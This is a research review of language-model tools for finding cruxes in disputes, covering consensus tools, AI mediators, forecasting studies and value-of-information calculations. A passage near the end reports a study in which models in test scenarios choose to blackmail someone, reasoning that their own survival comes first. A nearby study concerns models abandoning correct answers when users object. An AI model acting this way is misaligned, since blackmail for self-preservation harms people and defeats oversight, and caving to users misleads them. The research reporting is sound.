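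In a debate about whether housing is a guaranteed right, the model listed the interpretation of the motion as a clash point. One side argued that housing ought to be a guaranteed right, and the other that it already is. A coach using the tool noticed that the teams rarely engaged with each other and traced this to their different readings of the motion. If PEEL worked as intended, it would drop this pair of arguments because both conclusions can be true. That would leave out the most useful feedback for the teams, which is that they are answering different questions.

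Organizers of debate competitions often assign the sides, so a clash point may not be a crux for anyone. But in court, a judge's decision depends on how the disputed points are resolved, and researchers can compare a model's prediction with that decision.

In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to extract the points in dispute from 58,130 Hong Kong court cases. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to list these points, reason through the case step by step, and decide for or against the plaintiff. The model's decisions matched the court's in 80.3% of cases, but only 76.0% without the list of disputed points. On a collection of Chinese criminal cases, leaving out the list lowered the figure from 77.0% to 73.1%.

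The list therefore seems to help, although removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy more, by 10.8 points on the Hong Kong cases. But the improvement is only indirect evidence that the points are correct, because a list could help by organizing the case even if some of its points made no difference to the decision. To test whether a point was decisive, researchers could reverse the court's finding on it and see whether the model's decision changed. GPT-4 also extracted the points from court documents that included the judge's reasoning, whereas a model with only Ana's and Ben's letters would have to work out for itself what they dispute.

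*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) scores how closely models' accounts of the points in contention in legal disputes match reference answers, but it is hard to tell from these scores how often a model found the right point. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the texts' meaning, and 0.54 on ROUGE-L, which measures how far two texts use the same words in the same order. "Takings would fall" and "takings would not fall" score 0.86 against each other on ROUGE-L, although they are opposites, so an answer that gets a party's position backwards could still score high.

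*TruthSplit* compares worldviews instead of people. It has six ready-made profiles, including libertarian, religious-conservative and communist ones. Each profile contains core values, assumptions and definitions of contested terms. In the libertarian profile, for example, freedom means the absence of coercion, while in the ecological social-democratic one it means the capability to flourish.

The system keeps an argument's premises fixed and has a model reason about them from each worldview. For example, the social-democratic profile favours universal basic income because it promotes collective welfare, while the libertarian profile opposes compulsory redistribution because it conflicts with property rights. The system then traces each line of reasoning from values through beliefs and interpretation to a conclusion, and shows where the two diverge. A user can see whether the profiles start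 from different values or apply a shared value differently.

This makes values hard to miss, but it carries the opposite risk to PEEL's. Because the profiles consist largely of values and definitions, the system will tend to find conflicts over them even when these don't divide the people in a real dispute. Ana and Ben, for example, might share a worldview and disagree only about takings.

In a trial, 52 people rated the clarity of the system's analysis of disagreements at an average of 4.07 out of 5. The trial did not test whether the analysis was correct. Three philosophy students rated how important 16 ideological dimensions were to each worldview, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the system's (r = 0.33). In 39% of cases, the students differed by at least five points on a ten-point scale. If they disagree this much about what a libertarian cares about, a profile is a poor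 substitute for asking Ana and Ben what they care about.

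## Summarising group disagreement and mediating live disputes

A council with several hundred letters about a high street needs a summary of all of them, not a comparison of two. If the residents meet, the council may also want a mediator. Language models now do both jobs, but most of these systems are designed to help a group agree, and only a few are designed to show what divides it.

### Statements that split a group

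The tool Talk to the City turns interviews or survey answers into a report. A language model sorts the comments by topic and lists the claims people made, with the most common first. *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype feature that looks for disagreement instead. For each subtopic, the model reads the claims with the speakers' names attached and writes a "crux claim", a new statement meant to split the speakers as evenly as possible. It assigns each speaker to "agree" or "disagree" and explains why. Users can sort the crux claims by how many speakers are on each side.

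An even split doesn't make a statement a crux. Suppose ten residents write to the council, five for the closure and five against. The opponents reason like Ben, and two of the supporters reason like Ana. The other three expect both takings and pollution to fall, but they mainly want a quiet street and would support the closure whatever happened to either.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Would change sides if they were wrong about it |
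|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution would fall by more than 10% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Shop takings would fall by more than 5% | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| The closure would do more good than harm | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Sorting by evenness would put the statement about takings last, although it is the only useful crux of the three. The statement about pollution splits the residents in half but wouldn't change anyone's side. The remaining statement repeats the original question. The prototype has the same weakness. It was tested on essays about AI, and one of its crux claims was "The potential benefits of AI development outweigh its existential risks", which is close to what the essays were already arguing about.

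The feature also scores pairs of crux claims in a "controversy matrix". A speaker adds 1 to a pair's score by agreeing with one claim and disagreeing with the other, 0 by giving both the same answer, and 0.5 if either opinion is unknown. High scores are meant to show where opinions diverge most, but a pair can get the highest possible score when everyone agrees. This would happen if all ten residents wanted safer pavements and none wanted to demolish the church. A pair of claims that nobody had mentioned would get half the highest score.

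The model also has to work out who believes what, and it can get this wrong. In one run, it attributed the view that working on AI capabilities is crucial for alignment to the AI researcher Katja Grace, whose essay mentions this view only in a list of other people's opinions. The prototype used at most ten essays, and its write-up doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen.

### Votes instead of guesses

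Polis, an online consultation tool, measures agreement directly by having participants vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements. Participants can also add their own statements. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree or disagree on. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this map of disagreement with systems that produce a single consensus statement.

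Civic AI Conference's *Community Voices on AI* (2026) is a typical Polis report. It covers 61 people, 20 statements and 551 votes, and sorts the participants into three groups. The statement that people should always be able to reach a real person when using government services had 97% agreement and no disagreement. A tool that looked only for even splits would miss this result. The report also shows how incomplete the votes can be, since participants cast fewer than half of the 1,220 possible votes.

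A language model could fill the gaps by predicting the missing votes. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists this among the uses researchers have proposed for language models in Polis, along with summarizing the discussion and identifying consensus. The paper's own method is to write several statements, each representing a distinct opinion in the group. A council that used predicted votes would need to mark them clearly, or it would again be guessing what residents think.

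Even a complete set of votes reveals little about why people hold their views. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a process built around separate statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind them. In the example above, Polis would correctly record that residents split 5–5 on pollution and 8–2 on takings, but not that takings matter more. Combining the two tools would still help, because if residents voted on Talk to the City's crux claims, the council would at least know whether the disagreements were real.

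### Counting the main points

Key point analysis reduces a large collection of comments to a short list of main points and counts how many comments make each one. The council might learn that 140 letters mention lost trade and 60 mention air quality. These counts depend on how a model decides what each letter is mainly about, so they are less objective than they look.

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task on 1,260 public comments about a US rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food benefits. Four models labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in a word or two. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models got the side right 93–96% of the time on average. At that rate, they would put 55 to 92 of the 1,260 comments on the wrong side.

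The models agreed far less about the arguments. Even after software had merged labels with similar meanings, all four models gave the same main argument for only 1.4% of comments. For 78%, they gave three or four different ones. A convenience store worker, for example, complained that the rule would force the shop to stock food that would spoil. One model labelled this "Inventory waste", while others called it a burden on small shops. Both labels are reasonable, but the number of comments counted under "waste" would depend on which model was used.

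Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had written. Full agreement rose to 30% of comments. Accuracy on the main argument, measured against the human labels, ranged from 41% to 70% across models. Some of these errors may be differences of interpretation, because one comment can make several points. A human annotator who saw the models' labels for 40 comments revised their own label for 21.

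Even correct counts would show only how often residents give a reason, and a talking point can be as common as a crux.

### Whose views a summary leaves out

A written summary can include more detail than a list of key points, but it still leaves things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries are more likely to omit unusual opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. They also asked 4,500 other people to write their own opinion and rate how well a summary represented it. They then trained a small model on these ratings to score summaries.

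To examine minority views more closely, they collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for the question on tariffs and about 0.02 for the one on how AI changes life. By comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

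The researchers also used software to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as the claim that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. The average gaps for these opinions were 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the gaps. The two kinds of minority hardly overlapped. Many people who felt alone in their opinion had written something quite common, while people with unusual reasons often didn't realize their reasons were unusual.

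These gaps are modest, and the scoring model's scores have a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings. Off-the-shelf language models did worse, with correlations below 0.4, so a chatbot's judgement of whether a summary is fair is weak evidence.

The loss of unusual reasons is the bigger concern for someone looking for cruxes. If only one letter, from a shopkeeper, mentions that the delivery lorries can't use the back lane, a summary that follows the most common themes may leave that fact out, even though it could change many residents' minds.

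### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind designed the Habermas Machine to write a statement that everyone in a group will endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

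1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predictions to choose the best ones.
4. The members rank these and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to write new statements, and the members vote again.

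The members never talk to each other. The researchers trained the first model on statements that participants had rated highly and the second on participants' rankings, so the system is optimised to produce statements that participants endorse.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators had some training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized the opinions fairly.

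The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured this by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side from the percentage on the larger, so a group of five split 3–2 scores 20 and one split 4–1 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, so the mediation seems to have done more than expose people to other views. The mediator may not need to be an AI, since groups converged similarly in the rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement.

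The evidence about minorities is somewhat reassuring. Members on the minority side made up 29% of their groups on average, and a text analysis estimated that their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But this only measures how far a statement leans towards each side, and a statement can lean towards Ben's side without including his reason.

### Common ground that hides a crux

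We can learn little from the experiments about whether the Habermas Machine can locate a disagreement, because nobody asked it to or checked whether it did. Ana and Ben might both endorse a statement that the high street should be pleasant to visit and that any change should protect local shops. The statement would succeed by the study's standard, but it leaves out the question of whether takings would fall.

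If Ben then became more favourable to the closure, we wouldn't know whether he had changed his mind about takings or liked the tone of the statement. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that the study can't distinguish people who reasoned their way to common ground from people who were shown wording acceptable to all of them. The fall in division is some evidence against the second explanation, since people changed their own positions as well as approving a text. But in 60% of rounds participants reported that their view hadn't changed, and the study didn't track which beliefs had changed in the other rounds.

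*The Deliberative Deficit* suggests using a measure like the Deliberative Reason Index, which tests whether people who agree about the considerations also agree about what to do. Such a measure would be more informative about cruxes than endorsement. If Ana and Ben both endorsed the closure but still disagreed about takings, that would suggest something else had led them to agree on the closure.

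According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a critic named Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement they have accepted.

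Tessler and colleagues (2026) go further and suggest that a statement could take the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This would be much more useful to someone looking for cruxes. However, training a system for endorsement does not specifically reward choosing the right Y. Ana and Ben would both endorse a statement that they disagree about pollution, even if that is not their crux. Tessler and colleagues also warn that optimizing for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. Such statements are especially likely to omit what divides people.

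### A bot that looks for double cruxes

The Double Crux Bot was an attempt to automate the facilitator's role in CFAR's method. Two people started a session in Slack or Discord, and a GPT model helped them spell out their reasons and look for a double crux. The bot left any negotiation or solution to them. The developers recommended it for people who were building something together, not for conflicts over interests or personal values.

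In the developers' example, two colleagues disagree about whether their organization should adopt a code of conduct. One thinks a code would do harm if nobody enforced it, and the other thinks it would improve the culture even then. The developers suggest that the double crux might be whether such codes need enforcement. It is a double crux only if both colleagues expect the code to go unenforced. If they expect someone to enforce it, settling that question would give neither a reason to change their mind, and the bot would have found a difference that doesn't matter. A good facilitator would ask whether they expect enforcement before moving on.

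The bot is the tool closest to this report's question, but there seems to be no published evaluation of whether it found real cruxes. The developers did ask users for feedback. They stopped hosting the bot in May 2025, although the code is still available.

### Mediating a dispute over a basketball shirt

Researchers have tested model mediators more thoroughly in disputes that end in a deal. *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, by Hale, Kim and colleagues, uses a role-play in which a buyer expected a Kobe Bryant basketball shirt and received a generic one. According to the seller's instructions, the listing never promised a Kobe Bryant shirt. The two can bargain over a refund, an apology and the removal of the bad reviews they wrote about each other.

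In the first study, GPT-4 read 1,782 of these conversations and rated the need for a mediator after each exchange, from 1 to 10. Its average rating was 5.5 for conversations that ended in deadlock and 3.2 for those that ended in a deal, so it could recognize when a conversation was going badly. The researchers then showed 106 people one intervention by the model and one by a human novice, and 71 of them preferred the model's. The interventions they compared had not been sent to any buyer or seller.

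The second study had 98 live disputes, each with a novice human mediator. The parties reached a deal in 81% of disputes where the mediator intervened and 77% where the mediator stayed silent, a difference well within chance. The mediators don't seem to have helped much, so "better than a novice" is a low standard.

Hale and colleagues then compared when each novice intervened with when GPT-4o would have. Deadlock occurred in 11% of disputes where the timing was more similar than average, and in 29% of the rest. The model's better timing may explain the difference, but so may the fact that some disputes are easier. In a calm conversation, the model and the novice would both tend to stay silent, which counts as perfect similarity, and the parties would probably have reached a deal anyway. A separate comparison of the reasons for intervening excluded the silent mediators and again found fewer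 deadlocks when the novice's reasons matched the model's. This makes it less likely that easy disputes explain the whole difference, but only an experiment with a model as the live mediator could settle the question, and this study didn't include one.

People can also reach a deal without finding a crux. The obvious candidate here is what the listing said, but the buyer can accept a partial refund and delete the review without settling that. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, 2026) describes a hypothetical Israeli and Palestinian who disagree about both parts of a peace agreement, a halt to settlement building and official recognition of Israel. Each wants the part the other opposes, but in the paper's model both prefer an agreement with both parts to one with neither. A mediator could find this deal without learning why either person holds their view.

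### What the measures reward

Other tests of model facilitators also measure agreement, so a facilitator could do well on them by wearing people down. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money among charities, and the researchers compared consensus before and after discussion. The average consensus score rose by 27.9 points with Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 as facilitator, and by 17.3 with GPT-5 mini. *From Divergence to Consensus* (2025) counts how many rounds a group needs to agree on a proposal. ChatGPT 4.0 took fewer rounds than two other models, which sometimes needed a fourth or fifth.

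The table shows how each kind of system could appear to succeed while missing the crux between Ana and Ben.

| System | Measure of success | What it rewards | A failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk to the City's crux claims | How evenly the model thinks a claim splits people | Division | Choosing pollution over takings |
| Polis | Participants' votes | Accuracy about opinions | Treating every disputed statement as equally important |
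| Key point summaries | Match with human labels | Accuracy about content | Counting talking points |
| Habermas Machine | Endorsement, preference and reduced division | Satisfaction and agreement | A popular statement that never mentions takings |
| Double Crux Bot | User feedback | Satisfaction | A pleasant conversation about the consultation period |
| Model mediators | Raters' preferences and deals reached | Satisfaction and agreement | A weekend-only closure that leaves the facts unsettled |
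| Group facilitators | Rise in consensus, or speed | Agreement | Ben giving in because he is tired |

None of these measures tests whether a system has found what would change someone's mind. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls for judging such tools by the quality of deliberation instead of user satisfaction, and warns against premature consensus. That standard is sensible, but it would help here only if "quality" included accuracy about cruxes.

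Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, call the choice of what a chatbot should aim for "the goal problem". They criticize the use of movement towards the middle of an opinion scale as a measure of a chatbot's success. A person who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, or may be tired or deferring to the machine. Some moral questions may also have no sensible middle position. Their prototype, CONSIDER, argues the opposing side to help users understand their values better, whether or not they change their minds.

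### Common ground or the dispute?

If the council must decide next week and can't learn anything new before then, a statement of common ground may help it find a plan most residents could accept. If it has time to survey shoppers or run a trial closure, a summary that isolates the dispute would be more useful, because the council could use it to decide what to measure.

A common-ground summary can hide a disagreement. For example, residents may agree that they want a pleasant street with thriving shops, while half of them think this means keeping the road open. A council relying on the summary might close the road and only then discover the disagreement. The summary may also leave out information that only one person had, such as a shopkeeper's knowledge of a back lane.

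A summary of the dispute can make the town look more divided than it is, because it leaves out what residents agree on. It may also direct them to the wrong question, such as the one about pollution. If it puts someone on the wrong side, as Talk to the City's prototype may have done with Grace, that person has good reason to distrust the rest of the summary.

The council could ask for both, but should do so separately, because a single statement that everyone has to endorse tends to lose the sharpest points of conflict. The summary of the dispute should quote a sentence from each resident it places on a side, so they can correct mistakes. It should also include reasons that appear in only one or two letters.

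## Asking a model for cruxes in advance or comparing many of its answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If the council asked one twice whether to close the high street, it might recommend the closure both times but predict that takings would fall in one answer and hold up in the other. Reber and colleagues look for a model's cruxes in differences like this, so they treat a crux as a property of all the answers the model might give rather than of any single answer.

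They wanted to know whether these cruxes could be found with less computation than generating many answers takes. Suppose a coding agent skips every input that crashes its program because it assumed, without telling the user, that those inputs don't matter. If it could state that assumption before starting work, the user could correct it.

### Three ways to get a model's cruxes

Reber and colleagues used forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes in 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model with web search first wrote three scouting reports on each team, one each from the perspective of a traditional analyst, a statistician and a tactician. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, then forecast each game nine times, each time using a different pair of reports, one per team.

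They also used 15 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts for each question, searching the web again for each one.

They compared three methods of finding cruxes:

- Ask in advance. A model lists likely points of disagreement without seeing any forecast. For basketball, it reads all six scouting reports on the two teams. For Metaculus, it sees only the question.
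- Read one forecast. A model lists the factual premises that would change the forecast if they were false. This gave about 12 cruxes per game and 6 per Metaculus question.
- Compare pairs of forecasts. A model reads two forecasts and lists the facts on which they take opposite sides. It does this for every pair, even when both predict the same winner, because they may do so for conflicting reasons.

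For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would be decisive. Comparing forecasts produced a question about whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. (A turnover is a loss of the ball before the team can shoot.)

Comparing the 36 pairs of nine forecasts cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game, against about 1 cent for asking for cruxes in advance, not counting the forecasts themselves. Reber and colleagues used the cruxes from these comparisons as the reference set and tested how well the cheaper methods matched it.

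### Deciding when two cruxes match

Models can word the same crux in many ways, so the researchers had to group paraphrases. They used a reranker, a model that scores how well one text matches another, and software that merged the closest cruxes into clusters. They repeated this at three levels of strictness:

- Same question: the cruxes address the same point of disagreement, however they are worded.
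- Same resolution: answering one would necessarily answer the other, even if one is more specific.
- Same dispute: settling either would end the same disagreement between two forecasts.

For example, "Will world demand for oil still be growing in ten years?" and "Will it have peaked by then?" match at every level. "Will electric cars make up most new car sales?" doesn't match them under "same resolution", because we could answer it without knowing what happens to demand. The electric car question can match them under "same dispute" if two forecasts disagree about demand only because they disagree about electric cars. The main results use "same resolution".

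To measure the overlap between two sets of cruxes, the researchers took up to 25 from each set and clustered them together. The overlap is the share of clusters that contain cruxes from both sets.

This number can look low even when the sets are very similar, because a crux in a cluster by itself can't be shared. Suppose 50 cruxes form 12 clusters of three and 14 clusters of one. At most 12 of the 26 clusters, or 46%, could be shared.

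To allow for this, Reber and colleagues kept the clusters fixed and randomly shuffled the labels that showed which set each crux came from. The average overlap after many shuffles is the baseline. Its value can also be calculated. If n of the N cruxes come from one set, the chance that a cluster of c cruxes contains both kinds after a shuffle is:

P(shared) = 1 − C(N − n, c) / C(N, c) − C(n, c) / C(N, c)

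Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula subtracts from 1 the chance that every crux in the cluster comes from the first set and the chance that every crux comes from the second. With 25 cruxes from each set and a cluster of three, C(25, 3) is 2,300 and C(50, 3) is 19,600, so the result is 1 − 0.117 − 0.117, or about 77%. It is 51% for a pair and zero for a crux on its own. The baseline is the average over all clusters, which in this example is 12 × 0.765 / 26, or 35%.

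This baseline is demanding because it is the overlap we would expect if the two sets were random samples of the same pool of cruxes. Reber and colleagues write that models asked in advance "do worse than a random shuffle", which is true in the sense that the two sets tend to cover different things. It doesn't mean that a model would do better by naming questions at random, since random questions about basketball would match even fewer of the reference cruxes.

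### How well the cheaper methods did

| Method | Forecasts | Overlap with reference | Baseline | Below own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in advance | Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 games |
| Ask in advance | Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 questions |
| Read one forecast | Basketball | 18.8% | 25.1% | 47 of 59 games |
| Read one forecast | Metaculus | 48.5% | 44.0% | 2 of 15 questions |

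The baselines differ because the clusters are larger on Metaculus and one forecast yields fewer cruxes, so each overlap should be compared with its own baseline. When the researchers scored a single forecast, they removed the reference cruxes that came from comparing that forecast with others, because otherwise they would have been matching the forecast against its own contents.

Cruxes named in advance scored far below the baseline on both kinds of forecast. When the researchers split the basketball reference set into random halves, the halves overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as the reference set did with the cruxes named in advance. The low scores therefore weren't due to the reference cruxes being too varied for anything to match.

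Reading one forecast worked better than naming cruxes in advance. In basketball, the 12 or so cruxes from one forecast shared a cluster with 28.6% of the reference cruxes, while 25 cruxes named in advance shared one with 25.7%. But the same number of cruxes as the forecast gave, drawn at random from the pool, would have covered 37.8%, so one forecast still missed a lot. On Metaculus, one forecast did as well as this random baseline, although the average cluster there held about ten cruxes, so the test had little ability to detect a shortfall.

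Even nine forecasts may not be enough for a complete list of cruxes. In basketball, five of the nine forecasts gave 61% of the distinct cruxes and seven gave 83%, but the number of cruxes was still rising at nine. On Metaculus, the number seemed to level off at about five forecasts.

The benefit seems to come mostly from having many forecasts to read, because comparing them in pairs added little. When a model read each basketball forecast separately and the researchers pooled the results, the overlap was 28.2%, against a baseline of 30.8%. Separate reading takes nine readings instead of 36 comparisons but doesn't show which forecasts took opposite sides.

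### Checks on the result

One possible explanation is that the cruxes named in advance were vaguer. A crux can be a general claim, such as that Kentucky often turns the ball over, or it can give a value, such as a turnover rate of 12.0%. In basketball, 91% of the reference cruxes gave a value, compared with 32% of those named in advance.

Reber and colleagues therefore asked the model for more specific cruxes, and 97% of the new ones stated a value. The gap between the overlap and the baseline narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell. The overlap stayed at about 17%, so the more specific cruxes didn't match any more of the reference set. Rewriting the reference cruxes to be vaguer didn't help either.

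The gap also remained at every level of strictness. It ranged from 26 to 28 points in basketball and from 29 to 36 on Metaculus. When the researchers repeated the basketball test with three open models, each was below its baseline:

| Model | Cruxes per set | Overlap | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 25 | 38.3% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 11.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 14.4% | 30.3% |

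The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. When Qwen3 32B replaced GPT-5.4 nano as the model comparing the same forecasts, the gap shrank by about 11 points. Qwen3 found 59 cruxes per game, while GPT-5.4 nano found 160.

The matching is also uncertain. The researchers checked the reranker against another model's judgements of 2,000 pairs, not against people's. That model found only 34 matches, and just three paired a crux named in advance with a reference crux. The overlap is calculated from matches of this kind, and with only three to check against, we don't know how many the reranker missed.

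### Was it a fair test of self-prediction?

Reber and colleagues' results are good evidence that the cruxes these models list in advance are a poor guide to where the models' forecasts will differ. They also conclude that comparing many answers is unavoidable for high-stakes decisions, but there are several reasons to doubt this stronger claim.

Most of the prompts didn't ask the model where its own forecasts would differ. For basketball, the researchers asked where "reasonable analysts" would disagree. For Metaculus, only one of their eleven prompts told the model to imagine many copies of itself. Analysts may disagree about whether free throws will be decisive even if the model's forecasts never differ on it. Scoring the prompt about copies separately would be a better test of self-prediction.

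The model that named cruxes for Metaculus also had less information than the forecasters. For Frontier, the reference cruxes mentioned the restructuring of its rival Spirit Airlines and a bankruptcy-risk score that the forecasters had found online. The model naming cruxes could have named these only if it had learned about them in training.

In basketball, both had access to the same reports, but each forecast used only one report per team, so two forecasts could differ because their reports did. For example, the reports on Iowa State gave different season records, 27–7 and 26–6. A model that had read all the reports would have no reason to expect analysts to argue about such a discrepancy.

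Most of the models were small, and larger ones might do better. The Metaculus cruxes came from the more capable GPT-5.4, but it did not have the search results. In *CruxBench*, Dai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how capable a model is and how informative its cruxes are. But a model that is good at naming events that matter to a forecast could still be bad at predicting where its own forecasts will differ.

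### Did the reference cruxes matter?

A more basic problem is that the forecasts may not depend on the reference cruxes. The score counts every crux equally, so missing a star player's injury lowers a model's score as much as missing the number of turnovers in a game in early March. When a model summarized the evidence behind each basketball crux, its summaries included a season statistic, rank or record for 75% of the reference cruxes, compared with 11% of those named in advance. Many reference cruxes may therefore be details that a person could look up and that would barely change the forecast.

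In 30 of the 59 games, all nine forecasts picked the same winner, so whatever they disagreed about didn't change their pick. The gap was about as large in the other 29 games (16.0% against 40.5%), but this doesn't show that the cruxes decided the pick in those games, because no one settled a crux and checked whether the forecast changed.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied test scenarios in which models sometimes decide to blackmail someone and write in their reasoning that their own survival comes first. They removed such sentences, had the models regenerate the rest of the reasoning many times, and kept the versions in which the idea never returned. This made almost no difference to how often the models chose blackmail, whereas removing sentences in which the models planned what to do had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues agree with Reber and colleagues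 that one chain of reasoning is not enough to understand a model. But the blackmail result also means that a reason can appear in a model's answers without having much influence on them.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct test in *Would this change your answer?*. They edit a prompt, sample about 30 new responses, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". When an investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses had the error.

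The same method would work for cruxes. Researchers could tell the forecaster that Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers, then that it had forced only ten, and generate new forecasts each time. If the predicted chance of winning hardly changed, the number of turnovers would be a divergence but not a crux in CFAR's sense. Testing the items on both lists this way would show whether the list of cruxes named in advance had left out anything important.

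### What models know about themselves

Other studies suggest that models are poor at predicting their own behaviour in advance. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated at 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The models seemed to be describing AI assistants in general. The strongest models were no more accurate about themselves than smaller ones.

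Reber and colleagues found something similar when they changed which model wrote the forecasts. A model was only about one point better at predicting the cruxes of its own forecasts than the cruxes of another model's forecasts. A larger model may therefore get better at predicting its own cruxes without gaining any special information about itself.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* comes closer to CFAR's question of what would change your mind. In this 2025 paper, researchers asked models for a change to the input that would reverse their decision. By default, the models gave changes that worked but revealed little about what the decision depended on. When the models aimed for smaller changes, these often failed to reverse the decision. Prompting them to predict their own behaviour first didn't significantly help.

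Models do better when they explain an answer they are giving. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted each model's answer in a similar case. Reading the explanation eliminated 11–37% of their errors, and explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less. However, 5–15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong prediction. This fits Reber and colleagues' finding that reading one forecast works better than asking for cruxes in advance.

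It is unclear whether this involves special self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues think it does, because a model's own explanations were the most useful. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved. But a different model trained on the same examples did just as well, so the improvement probably came from the examples.

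### From a model's forecasts to people's disputes

None of this tests whether a model can find the crux between Ana and Ben. Reber and colleagues allowed only factual cruxes, so a disagreement about values could not appear on either list. Comparing a model's answers would also miss any assumption common to all the answers, even if Ana and Ben disagree about it.

Asking in advance might even work better for people than for the model's own forecasts, because the researchers mostly asked where reasonable analysts or forecasters would disagree. They could test this by showing both lists to basketball analysts who had picked different winners and asking which questions would change their minds.

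The council could use the comparison method on its several hundred letters by having a model contrast letters from opposite sides. With only Ana's and Ben's letters, there is one pair to compare. A model could write a hundred more letters in Ben's name, but the differences between them would show only where the model is unsure about Ben.

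## Measuring how much a crux would move beliefs

If a council has a list of ten possible cruxes but only enough money to investigate one, it needs to know how much the answer to each would change Ana's and Ben's views. The usual measure is value of information (VOI), which is how much an answer is expected to reduce a person's uncertainty.

### Calculating the value of an answer

Researchers measure uncertainty as entropy. If someone gives a claim the probability x, their entropy is:

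H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

The unit of uncertainty is the bit. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. At 80% they have 0.72 bits, at 99% they have 0.08, and if they are certain they have none.

VOI is a person's entropy now minus the entropy they expect to have once they know the answer:

VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

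Someone's current probability for the main claim is p, and their probability that the answer to the possible crux is "yes" is q. Their probability for the main claim would become p₁ if they learned the answer was "yes" and p₀ if they learned it was "no".

For Ana, the main claim is that closing the street would be good for the town, and the possible crux is whether takings would fall by more than 5%. She is at 80% now, gives a fall a 20% chance, and would move to 30% if takings fell and 92.5% if they didn't:

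0.722 − 0.2 × 0.881 − 0.8 × 0.384 = 0.24 bits

For Ben, the same calculation gives:

0.811 − 0.8 × 0.469 − 0.2 × 0.610 = 0.31 bits

The pollution question is worth only 0.004 bits to Ana and 0.002 to Ben. They are 60 points apart on both questions, but the takings question is worth about 60 times as much to Ana and more than 150 times as much to Ben.

VOI depends on how likely each answer is, so cruxes that nobody believes, such as the claim that school uniforms eat people, score zero. But restatements can still score highly. Learning whether "the closure would do more good than harm" would remove all of Ana's uncertainty, so this useless crux has the highest VOI possible for her, 0.72 bits.

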